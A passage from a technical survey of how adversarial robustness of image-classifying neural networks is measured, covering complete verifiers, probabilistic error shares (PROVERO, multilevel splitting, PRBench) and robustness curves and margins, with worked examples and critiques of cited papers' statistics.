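| *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* | one at a time | 107,496 units |

The figure of 15 units comes from Athavale and colleagues' description of the earlier tool. They say global verifiers before TwoSafe were limited to tens of neurons, but this overlooks VHAGaR's result on 540 neurons. The tools are designed for different questions, so they can't be ranked by these sizes. Small networks can still be useful. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on networks that classify particles at CERN and recognise human activities from wearable devices, the latter with 561 inputs.

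Complete verification of robustness around individual inputs is still slow when repeated over a whole test set. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds it up by verifying groups of images that activate similar units. Its tool, BaVerLy, processes each image separately up to an intermediate layer and then treats the group as one problem. If the proof fails, BaVerLy removes the image that seems responsible and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the images one by one, and at best it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

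How a network was trained can affect verification more than its size does. The verifier failed on the adversarially trained teacher network behind AD-CERT, while the CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units had been trained to make proofs easy. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that designers would ideally verify every possible input, but global verifiers cannot handle networks of the necessary size. In practice, most designers check the inputs in a test set and accept that the result guarantees nothing about other inputs.

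## The share of perturbations that cause an error

A proof of robustness has to cover every perturbation within ε, so a single adversarial example rules it out. Researchers who study accidental disturbances, such as sensor noise or a change in the light, consider this the wrong standard because such disturbances aren't chosen to fool the network. Engineers who plan for them need to know how often they cause an error. They can't learn this from one adversarial example, which could exist whether a billionth of the perturbations within ε cause errors or half of them do.

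Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, add that the worst-case standard is often too strict to be informative. They cite a well-trained ImageNet network that has adversarial examples within 2/255 of more than 90% of its inputs. A drop of rain on the camera changes a picture by more than that, so a worst-case analysis cannot distinguish networks that cope well with rain from those that don't. Safety requirements also often specify a tolerable failure rate. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* mentions proposals to set such rates for the perception systems of self-driving cars.

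### Counting perturbations instead of inputs

The *error share* of a network f at an input x is the probability that a random perturbation δ changes the label:

s(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ], with δ drawn from a stated distribution.

The distribution is often uniform over the ball of size ε, which makes s(x) the fraction of the ball's volume that the network labels differently from x. Some papers compare the output with the true label instead. Others call the error share *adversarial density*, or report its complement, 1 − s(x), as *probabilistic robustness*.

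Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε, while the error share is the share of perturbations of a single input that cause an error. Suppose a network has adversarial examples within ε of all 100 test images, but they fill only a millionth of the ε-ball around each image. Its adversarial frequency is 100% and its average error share is 0.0001%. A second network has adversarial examples within ε of only 10 of the images, but they fill half the ball around each of those. Its adversarial frequency is 10% and its average error share is 5%. The first network is far more robust to random noise than the second, but far less robust to an attacker.

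If ε is below ρ, the error share is zero. Above ρ, the distance alone does not determine it.

### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate the error share is to perturb the input at random n times and count the errors. This needs no access to the network's internals and works for any architecture.

If the true share is s, the probability of seeing no error in n draws is (1 − s)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when s is about 3/n, so n draws without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the share is below about 3/n. A thousand draws without an error give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million draws. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* reports an average of 3 milliseconds per draw for large ImageNet networks, so three million draws would take two and a half hours for one image.

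Estimating a small share takes more draws than bounding it. Estimating a share of one in a million to within about 10% requires roughly 100 errors, which takes about 100 million draws.

### Multilevel splitting

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, in which Webb and colleagues formally defined this kind of robustness in 2018, uses a method for rare events called *multilevel splitting*. It replaces one very improbable event with a series of moderately improbable ones. For uniform noise, it works roughly like this:

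1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations and record how far the correct label leads its strongest rival after each one.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest leads. If the largest lead among them is 6, the probability of a lead of at most 6 is about 0.1.
3. Copy these 100 and move the copies by small random steps within the ball, rejecting any step that raises the lead above 6. This produces 1,000 new perturbations that all have a lead of at most 6.
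4. Again keep the 100 with the smallest leads, which sets a lower level, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

If this takes six rounds, the estimated error share is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Each round needs extra steps to spread the copies out, but the total can still be far below the millions of draws that plain sampling requires.

The method relies on the lead shrinking gradually on the way to an error. If a small pocket of adversarial examples lies among perturbations with large leads, the search may move toward other regions and underestimate the share. The estimate therefore has no guaranteed error bound, and *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* gives this as the main difference from its own method.

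### PROVERO's sequential tests

PROVERO is a tool that checks whether the error share is below a threshold θ, rather than estimating the share. The user chooses θ, a margin η, and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the share is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if the share is above θ + η. It gives no guarantee if the share is between these values.

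A share far from the threshold takes few draws to recognise, so PROVERO tries the easy cases first. For θ = 10% and η = 0.1%, it begins by testing whether the share is close to 0 or above 10%, and then whether it is close to 10.1% or near 100%. If neither test settles the question, it narrows each interval to the half nearest the threshold and tests again with more draws. When the true share is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 draws to return "no" with 99% confidence. The simple baseline method always needs 55 million.

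In tests on 33 MNIST networks and five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units, PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases. ERAN, a worst-case verifier, timed out on all the ImageNet networks, and on the MNIST networks it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once ε exceeded 0.05. However, the two tools check different properties, and a "yes" from PROVERO is a much weaker result than a proof from ERAN.

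PROVERO reportedly needs 27 to 687 times fewer draws than the simple method, but the simple method uses unusually many. The factor of 687 is for the MNIST networks with θ = 0.01%, η = 0.1% and δ = 1%, where PROVERO took 80,424 draws on average. By the binomial formula, an ordinary test that takes 10,600 draws and returns "yes" if at most four cause errors meets the same two guarantees. Sequential testing clearly helps when the share is far from the threshold, but at these settings a well-chosen fixed sample needs fewer draws.

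### Opponents who do not sample at random

A low error share does not guarantee safety from an attacker who looks for the worst perturbation, however rare it is. Even an attacker who guesses at random can succeed by trying repeatedly. With an error share of 0.1%, a thousand random attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one error.

The PROVERO paper accepts that an attacker will exploit the weakest point, and gives two replies. The first is that randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so a rare adversarial example of the base network can't change the result unless errors make up a large share of the votes. A base network with a larger ρ may therefore give a worse smoothed classifier than one with a smaller ρ and fewer errors under noise. This is a good reason to choose base networks by error share, but only for systems that use smoothing.

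Second, they reply that the error share can be used in place of distances that depend on the attack. They define the *adversarial hardness* of an input as the largest ε at which PROVERO certifies an error share below 0.1%. They compared it with the size of the smallest successful perturbations that two attacks found on 25 images per network. The correlation averaged 0.86 for projected gradient descent and 0.84 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but it varied widely between networks, from 0.39 to 0.99 for the second attack.

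These correlations show that, within one network, images that withstand more noise also tend to withstand larger attacks. The developers also suggest using adversarial hardness to compare two networks. Their data do not test this, because two networks could each have a perfect correlation across images and still differ greatly in how much closer to an image an attack finds an error than random noise does.

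### Tolerating a small share of errors

Huang and colleagues call a network *ε-weakened robust* at an input if it correctly labels more than a fraction 1 − ε of the surrounding ball. Here ε is the tolerated error share, not the size of the perturbation. They turn this share back into a distance by taking the largest radius at which the network meets this condition, which replaces ρ.

They argue that ρ, the worst-case radius, can leave out almost all of the region where a network works well. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, increasing the radius by 10% multiplies the volume by more than 10³². If a few adversarial examples prevent ρ from being 10% larger, the ball of radius ρ leaves out nearly everything the network gets right. ρ is also small for any input close to one edge of a large safe region.

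On a small CIFAR-10 network, the radii that ERAN could prove free of adversarial examples were usually below 2 brightness steps. When up to 0.1% of perturbations were allowed to cause an error, 70% of the inputs passed at 18.5 steps. Part of this gap arises because ERAN can only give lower bounds on the worst-case radii, but those radii must still be small. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks at 8 steps succeeded on almost every input of popular networks.

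They also measured four larger CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average radius in brightness steps, in the ℓ∞ norm, for correctly labelled inputs:

| Network | 1% tolerated | 10% tolerated | 15% tolerated | 20% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| RegNetX | 52.9 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| DPN92 | 34.4 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 59.8 |

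For ResNet18, raising the tolerated share from 1% to 20% increases the radius by less than a quarter, so errors quickly become common once they begin. For DenseNet121, the radius drops from 64.3 to 61.8, which must be a measurement artifact because a higher tolerance can never reduce the true radius. The search for the radius may be the cause, since it assumes without proof that the error share always grows with the size of the ball.

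The stated confidence in these results is also too high. Huang and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance of wrongly accepting an input, but their formula uses s(1 − s) for the standard deviation of a single draw, which should be √(s(1 − s)). For a tolerated share of 1%, the formula gives 891 draws, and an input passes with up to 7 errors. An input with a share of exactly 1%, which should fail, passes about one time in three. The radii are still useful as approximations, since 7 errors in 891 draws rule out a share above 2.2% with 99.9% confidence.

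An exact answer is no easier to compute when some errors are tolerated. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether the error share is below a given limit is PP-complete. PP contains every problem in NP, so deciding this exactly is at least as hard as worst-case verification. Sampling is fast only because it allows a margin around the limit and a small chance of a wrong answer. For ResNet18, a sampling test with a tolerated error share of 0.01% took 40 seconds, compared with almost 50 minutes for ERAN.

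An error share can also account for how much each mistake matters. A self-driving car that mistakes a car for a truck will still avoid it, so engineers can accept "truck" as an answer and measure only the share of dangerous mistakes. The share can also be measured around inputs that the network mislabels. For about 4% of the test images that RegNetX got wrong, it was right on more than 99% of the surrounding ball.

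### Training for a low error share

If only random noise matters, training on random noise should take less compute than adversarial training and perhaps work better. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 229 networks of ten architectures on seven data sets.

The comparison included ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training and several methods designed to lower the share of perturbations that cause an error. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* proposed one of these, *corruption training*, which adds one random perturbation to each training image. *CVaR training* draws 20 perturbations per image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss. AT-PR, a 2025 method, uses adversarial training to lower the error share. It runs several attacks on an image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of misclassified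 inputs, since removing large regions reduces the error share most.

The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and pixel values from 0 to 1. PGD is standard adversarial training, and KL-PGD is a variant that searches for the perturbation with the largest effect on the network's output probabilities. Training used perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues measure correctness under noise only for images that the network labels correctly without noise. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, also include the images it mislabels without noise and count them as failures.

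| Training | Accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, correct images | Noise 0.12, correct images | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Corruption | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
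| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The first row shows that the error share is a poor measure of resistance to attacks. The ordinary network keeps the correct label for 97.6% of random perturbations, but AutoAttack causes an error on every image with perturbations of about the same size.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training reduces the error share "for free", and usually does so better than methods designed for the purpose. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods. Among correctly labelled images, their figures support this at every noise level. But adversarial training also lowers accuracy, and the error share excludes images the network mislabels. If those images count as failures, corruption training gives the best result at a noise level of 0.03,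 almost 10 points ahead of PGD, and takes a tenth of the time PGD does.

Zhang and colleagues leave these images out because a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. Counting them as failures also avoids giving credit for consistent mistakes. With noise of 0.12, adversarial training does better under either convention. However, the corruption-trained network was trained only on noise of up to 0.03, and someone who expected noise of 0.12 would presumably train on noise of that size.

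Methods that train on random noise also generalize better to new images. Under noise of 0.03, corruption-trained networks were correct about 5 percentage points less often on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of 11 points for PGD. AT-PR has a similarly large gap to PGD. It is also the slowest method in the table, taking 160 seconds for each pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for corruption training.

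The benchmark takes only 100 draws per image. This is enough to estimate an average over thousands of images, but too few to judge whether a single image has an error share below 1%, which Zhang and colleagues also report. An image with a true share of 2% passes 40% of the time by producing at most one error in 100 draws.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

An error share is meaningful only for a given distribution of perturbations, and the choice of distribution can change the result considerably. In PRBench, the ordinary ResNet18 was correct under 47% of uniform perturbations of nominal size 0.12, but under only 31% of Gaussian perturbations of the same nominal size. Defenders of the measure say that engineers should justify a distribution for each application. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2026) that this is often impossible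 because the true distribution is rarely known.

One proposal is to choose a set of plausible perturbation distributions and report the largest error share that any of them produces. The result depends on how wide the set is. If the set contains only uniform noise, the result is the usual error share. If it contains every distribution within the ball, including those that always produce one particular perturbation, the measure becomes the worst case again.

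To search the set, Wang and colleagues train a small network to generate noise from a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. They generate the noise at low resolution, enlarge it to the size of the image and limit it to ε. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the margin by which the classifier favors the correct label. They then add noise from the mixture to test images and count the errors. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the error share was 2.8% for uniform noise, 4.7% for Gaussian noise and 23.7% for the learned noise. AutoAttack found a perturbation that caused an error on every image.

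The search missed the worst distribution in Wang and colleagues' own experiment, although they call their estimate conservative. They prove that noise that can depend on the image can do at least as much harm as noise that can't. Yet in the experiment, image-dependent noise caused errors in only 15.8% of cases, compared with 26.8% for independent noise and 35.1% for noise that depended only on the label. The learned noise therefore gives a lower bound on the largest error share, not the upper bound an engineer would need to guarantee safety.

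### Guarantees across inputs

An error share describes one input, so comparing networks requires combining the shares of many inputs. One way is to report the fraction of inputs whose share is below a chosen tolerance. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise this because somebody has to justify the tolerance. A finite sample also cannot establish with certainty that an input meets the tolerance, so the method needs a confidence level as a second parameter. The result then combines three probabilities (the error share, the fraction of inputs and the confidence level), which makes it hard to interpret in practice.

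Mu and Lim's alternative, *tower robustness*, uses the tower law of probability theory, which states that the average error share over all inputs equals the probability that a random perturbation of a random input causes an error. This probability requires no tolerance and is easy to interpret. Mu and Lim combine it with a statistical test to obtain a guarantee.

Averaging hides how errors are distributed across inputs. A network with an error share of 1% on every input has the same average as one that fails under all perturbations on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. The first network passes on all inputs with a tolerance of 2% and on none with a tolerance of 0.5%, while the second passes on 99% of inputs with either tolerance. If the noise changes from moment to moment, a second run on the same scene would usually correct a mistake by the first network, but never one by the second.

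A guarantee for new inputs also depends on how many different inputs are tested, because more perturbations of the same image give no information about images outside the test set. If a network makes no error on any perturbation tried on 10,000 test images, its overall error share could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

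## The whole distribution of distances, and whether the measures rank networks alike

A *robustness curve* is the graph of adversarial frequency φ(ε) against ε. Its height at any ε is the share of inputs whose distance ρ to the nearest adversarial example is at most ε, so the curve is the cumulative distribution function of ρ. It never falls, because increasing ε can only add failures. For ten inputs, it rises in steps of 10 percentage points, one at each of the ten distances.

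Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed the curve as a way to analyze robustness without choosing a threshold, and defined two versions of it. Their *robustness curve* counts inputs that the network mislabels without any perturbation as failures, so it starts at the ordinary error rate. Their *margin curve* counts only changes of label, so it starts at zero. The two versions are the same for networks A and B because both networks label all ten inputs correctly.

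The main argument for publishing the curve is that it lets readers apply their own threshold. A security team whose attackers are limited to 20 brightness steps, for example, can read the curve's height at 20. Few papers report enough thresholds for this. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a few thresholds, and only five for a wide range.

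The curve costs more to compute than a single count, and it gives no single number for a leaderboard.

### Reading the measures off the curve

All the measures that summarise the distances in a sample can be recovered from its curve:

| Measure | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial frequency at ε | height of the curve at ε |
| Smallest observed distance | point where the curve leaves zero |
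| Quantile for a share σ | smallest ε at which the curve reaches σ |
| Mean minimum distance | area between the curve and the 100% line |
| Severity at ε | ε − (area under the curve up to ε) / φ(ε) |

To see why the mean is an area, give each of n inputs a horizontal strip of height 1/n that runs from the vertical axis to the input's distance ρ. Stacked in order of length, the strips exactly fill the space above the curve. For network A, the strips have a height of 0.1 and lengths of 2, 4, 19 and so on up to 43, so their total area is 25.0, the mean distance. As a formula,

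E[ρ] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − φ(t)) dt.

The average certified radius is likewise the area above a curve, drawn from certified radii instead of true distances.

Severity follows from the area on the other side of the curve. An input with ρ below ε counts as a failure at every perturbation size from ρ to ε, so it adds (ε − ρ)/n to the area under the curve. The inputs that fail within ε make up a share φ(ε) and have an average distance of μ(ε), which gives

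∫₀^ε φ(t) dt = φ(ε) · (ε − μ(ε)), and therefore μ(ε) = ε − (1/φ(ε)) · ∫₀^ε φ(t) dt.

At ε = 20, network A's failures have distances of 2, 4 and 19. They add 1.8, 1.6 and 0.1 to the area under the curve, for a total of 3.5. Since φ(20) is 0.3, severity is 20 − 3.5/0.3 = 8.3, which matches the average of the three distances. The capped mean, which counts every distance above 20 as 20, is the area above the curve up to ε = 20, or 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

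The curve is not enough to calculate the error share or the maximum perturbation bound Φ. The error share depends on how much of the surrounding ball the network gets wrong, and Φ covers inputs outside the sample.

### Which of the two networks is more robust

The measures disagree about A and B:

| Measure | A | B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest observed distance | 2 | 15 | B |
| Frequency at 10 | 20% | 0% | B |
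| Frequency at 20 | 30% | 50% | A |
| Severity at 20 | 8.3 | 17 | B |
| Capped mean at 20 | 16.5 | 18.5 | B |
| Median | 27.5 | 20 | A |
| Mean | 25.0 | 19.6 | A |

The measures disagree because the two curves cross. A has two fragile inputs and B has none, so A's curve lies above B's from 2 steps until they meet at 16, where each network has two failures. B therefore has the lower adversarial frequency at thresholds in that range. From 17 to 43 steps, A's curve is below B's and A has the lower frequency. The ranking by quantile also reverses, since 20% of inputs fail within 4 steps for A and 16 for B, but 30% fail within 19 steps for A and 17 for B.

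As the threshold rises, the measures based on areas switch from B to A later than the frequency does. B still has the better capped mean at a threshold of 20, because A's early failures have added more area under its curve than B's later ones. A overtakes B on capped mean at about 24.8, but B remains better by severity until the threshold reaches 35. At a threshold of 30, therefore, A is better by frequency and capped mean, while B is better by severity.

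Neither network is more robust in every respect. B is the better choice if attackers can change pixels by at most 10 steps, and A is better if they can always use 20 steps. The mean distance also favours A, but much of A's advantage comes from inputs that withstand more than 24 steps, by which point all of B's inputs have failed. That part of the advantage doesn't matter if attackers never make changes that large.

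### When the measures must agree

Suppose that one network's curve is never above another's, which statisticians call *first-order stochastic dominance*. At every threshold, the network with the lower curve has no more failures than the other. Its quantiles are at least as large, because its curve reaches any given height at the same distance or a greater one. Its mean and capped mean are also at least as large, because the area above its curve is at least as large. The two networks may tie on some of these measures, but none can rank the network with the higher curve as more robust.

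Severity can still favour the network with the higher curve, because an input whose distance rises past ε drops out of the average.

If the curves cross, however, the networks' ranking by adversarial frequency depends on the threshold. Plotting both curves therefore shows whether the choice of threshold can change the ranking.

### Crossing curves in published work

Göpfert and colleagues draw the curves of two linear classifiers from an earlier paper by Tsipras and colleagues, and the curves cross. Each input has one feature that usually matches the label and many others that are weakly related to it. Suppose the strong feature is right 90% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.05 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right, because their average has a standard deviation of 0.01.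 But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.1 makes it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1, is wrong on 10% of inputs and stays at 10% for every ℓ∞ change below 1. The averaging classifier is more accurate for changes up to about ε = 0.037 and less accurate for larger ones.

Two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate finite lists of thresholds, there are a data distribution and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier has fewer failures at every threshold on the first list and the other has fewer at every threshold on the second. In their construction, the inputs lie on a line and each classifier has a single boundary, far from the other's. Each input is close to only one boundary, so it affects only one curve in the relevant range. One can therefore choose the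 inputs' distances to each boundary to make the curves cross at any desired points.

They also found crossings among real networks. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that PGD could make each network mislabel, including images the network mislabels without any perturbation. All the networks have the same small architecture, with two convolutional layers. KW training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Maximum margin regularisation (MMR) pushes the boundaries between labels away from the training images. One variant combines MMR with adversarial training, and the other, MMR-UNIV, is designed for several norms at once.

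| Training | Failures at 1/255 | Failures at 4/255 | Failures at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| KW | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| MMR with adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| MMR-UNIV | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Among the four robust training methods, adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, while KW rises from third to first. All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use. With 10,000 test images, chance cannot explain the reversal between adversarial training and KW, though it could explain the one-point difference between adversarial training and MMR-UNIV at 8/255. But the figures come from attacks, so each network's true curve may be higher than the measured one, and the gap may differ between networks.

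A curve can also show that a network was trained for one threshold. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained with MMR to withstand changes of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. This could mean that training moved the boundaries just beyond the threshold used in testing. That would improve robust accuracy at 0.1 but do little for larger changes.

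### Distances computed with a complete verifier

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) computed the distances with complete verifiers to avoid the uncertainty of attacks. They began with 12 fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST, trained without any defence. From the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, they used those that each network labelled correctly. They measured distances in the ℓ∞ norm on a scale from 0 to 1.

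For each image, the search covers a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, about half a brightness step apart. An ordinary binary search can stall for an hour on one hard query, so this search runs two queries in parallel, at the points that divide the remaining interval into three equal parts. Suppose these points are 0.1 and 0.2. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.2, the query at 0.1 is unnecessary and the search cancels it. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.1, the search cancels the query at 0.2. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.1 while the other query is still running, the search starts a new query in the remaining interval.

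Running two queries at once reduced the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but used a quarter more processor time. Eight parallel queries reduced it to 4,433 seconds but used 2.7 times as much processor time as a single query. With the two-query search, computing the 2,301 distances took more than 8,000 processor-hours. The result for each image is the largest grid value with a proof of robustness. An unanswered query left a gap between this value and the smallest grid value with an adversarial example for only 2.6% of the images.

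Among these networks, too, the ranking changed with the threshold. On the training images, the network relu_4_1024 had a robust accuracy of 93% at ε = 0.012, compared with 100% for the network net. At ε = 0.04, relu_4_1024 led by 66% to 49%. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 images. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 had a larger lead, 71.9% to 40.4%, but at 0.012 net led by only 94.8% to 93.9%, which is within the sampling error. The larger sample therefore confirms that the gap between these networks depends strongly on ε, but it doesn't confirm that their order changes.

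### The shape of the distribution

For 11 of the 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues found the distances consistent with a *log-normal* distribution, which has a long tail of large distances and in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve. If this held in general, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms would describe the whole robustness curve, and a small sample would be enough to estimate how many inputs fail at very small perturbations.

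Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and theoretical curves and rejects the theoretical one if the gap is too large to be chance. With about 100 images per network, the test can miss a moderate departure. When they added 400 more images for five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test, which they consider too strict for large samples of values rounded to a grid. Rounding may contribute, but a larger sample also makes a real departure easier to detect. It is safer to conclude that the distances are approximately log-normal. The approximation can be good in the middle of the curve and poor among the most fragile inputs.

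Adversarial training usually changed the shape of the distance distribution. Bosman and colleagues trained two of the MNIST architectures adversarially, each with two methods, and the distances for test images failed the test for a log-normal distribution in all four networks. Results for other data sets and architectures were mixed, and many of those distances were too imprecise to determine the shape. The log-normal description is therefore least reliable for networks trained to be robust.

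Adversarial training also greatly increased the distances, but the size of the improvement depends on how one treats mislabelled images. These are the results for relu_4_1024 on 100 test images. The last column, calculated from the other two, assigns a distance of zero to every mislabelled image.

| Training | Images labelled correctly | Mean distance, correct images | Mean distance, all images |
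|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 100 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| PGD | 77 | 0.290 | 0.223 |

Among correctly labelled images, PGD training gives clearly larger distances than training with the fast gradient sign method. If mislabelled images are counted as having distance zero, the two methods tie. Their robustness curves must cross, because the PGD-trained network starts with 23% failures and the other starts with none.

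### Training and test images

If the distances were the same for training and test images, developers could measure robustness on the data they already have. Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of distances for any of the 12 networks. But with about 100 images in each group, the statistical test detects a difference only if the two curves are roughly 20 percentage points apart somewhere. The average distance is lower on the test images for ten of the networks and equal for the other two, with a typical difference of 5% to 10%, which suggests a small gap. Since the study used the same 100 test images for every network, the gap may exist only because those images are slightly harder.

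With 1,000 images in each group, the test detects differences of about 6 points. Bosman, Münz and colleagues used samples of this size for three of the networks and found a significant difference for one. They also found that the curves differ significantly between digits, so a network with a good overall curve can still be much easier to attack on one digit than on others.

### Whether networks find the same inputs fragile

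Two networks with identical curves may fail on different images. Bosman and colleagues therefore compared the distances image by image, using a rank correlation that is 1 if two networks order the images identically and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across all pairs of the 12 networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on training images (range 0.18 to 0.82) and 0.39 on test images (range 0.13 to 0.72).

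An image that is easy to attack on one network tends to be easy to attack on another, but there are many exceptions. Networks with similar architectures usually agreed more. The lower figures on test images suggest that training makes networks treat the images they learned from more alike than other images. Someone who cares about particular inputs, such as one important traffic sign, needs to measure those inputs on each candidate network, because neither the overall curve nor another network's distances can reliably predict the results.

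### Larger images

The exact method soon reached its limits on CIFAR-10 and on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of road signs, so Bosman and colleagues switched to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors. They still allowed an hour per query. For each network, the table covers 100 test images per data set, excluding those the network mislabelled. The gap is the average difference, in brightness steps, between the largest ε with a proof of robustness and the smallest ε with an adversarial example.

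| Network | Training | Images with no query answered | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | PGD | 0% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small residual network | Ordinary | 19% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small residual network | Fast gradient sign method | 60% | 6.9 |
| GTSRB, ten-layer network | Ordinary | 0% | 4.1 |
| GTSRB, ten-layer network | PGD | 0% | 12.2 |

For the PGD-trained traffic-sign network, the gap of 12 steps is wider than the usual threshold of 8. The true curve could lie almost anywhere in a broad band, so we can't tell whether the network is more robust than its ordinary counterpart at that threshold. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis because the distances were too incomplete. The images a verifier can solve are also probably not typical, so a curve based on them alone would be biased.

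### The robustness margin

Kielhöfer and colleagues accept that the distribution is more informative than robust accuracy but want a single number for comparing networks. Their *robustness margin* is the perturbation size at which a chosen share σ of the correctly labelled inputs fails:

φ(ε_σ) = σ.

The margin is the σ-quantile of ρ, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. With σ = 5%, a margin of 0.02 means that 95% of the inputs withstand any change of up to 0.02. Robust accuracy is instead the share of inputs that withstand perturbations up to a size chosen in advance.

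Kielhöfer and colleagues argue for the margin because engineers already know how to choose σ. Many industries set an acceptable defect rate, while choosing ε requires knowledge of both the application and neural network verification. The margin also directly gives the amount of disturbance a network tolerates at a given failure rate. But someone still has to judge whether that amount is large enough for the application, which takes much of the knowledge needed to choose ε. The ranking can also depend on σ, as it does for A and B. Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge this, but the values they recommend are small, which focuses the comparison on fragile inputs.

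The margin must be estimated from a sample, and the paper proposes two ways to compute a confidence interval for it. The *non-parametric* estimator sorts the measured distances and takes two of them as the limits. If σ is 5% and there are 200 inputs, about 10 of them should lie below the true margin, and the binomial distribution gives the range of counts around 10 that could plausibly occur by chance. The 95% interval then runs from the 5th smallest distance to the 17th smallest. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the curve.

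The *parametric* estimator assumes that the distances are log-normal. It computes the mean m and standard deviation s of their logarithms and estimates the margin at σ = 5% as e^(m − 1.645s). If the logarithms have a mean of ln 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is about 0.026. The interval comes from a standard formula based on the noncentral t distribution. It is narrower because this estimator uses every distance, not just the smallest few. If the distances are not log-normal, however, more data will not remove the error this causes.

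Kielhöfer and colleagues tested both estimators on three of the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues had studied. They repeatedly drew random samples of 10 to 850 from up to 1,000 distances per network, and called one network more robust than another only if the two networks' confidence intervals did not overlap. The parametric estimator needed about 100 inputs to identify the more robust network reliably, and the non-parametric one needed at least 200. With fewer inputs, both usually gave overlapping intervals instead of a wrong answer. A tester can therefore add inputs gradually and stop once the intervals separate, although checking repeatedly increases the chance of a false result.

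With fewer than 20 inputs, the non-parametric estimator often rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust. This is expected from the binomial formula, which gives a 36% chance that none of 20 inputs has a distance below the true 5% margin. The interval from the smallest to the fourth smallest of the 20 distances contains the margin only about 63% of the time. A proper lower limit at σ = 5% requires at least 72 inputs.

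The estimate that half as many inputs would be enough depends on the assumption that the distances are log-normal. One of the three networks failed Bosman and colleagues' test for this, yet its parametric intervals still agreed with the estimate from 850 inputs, so the method works despite some departure from the assumption. But none of the three was trained adversarially, and adversarial training changed the distribution's shape more often than anything else did.

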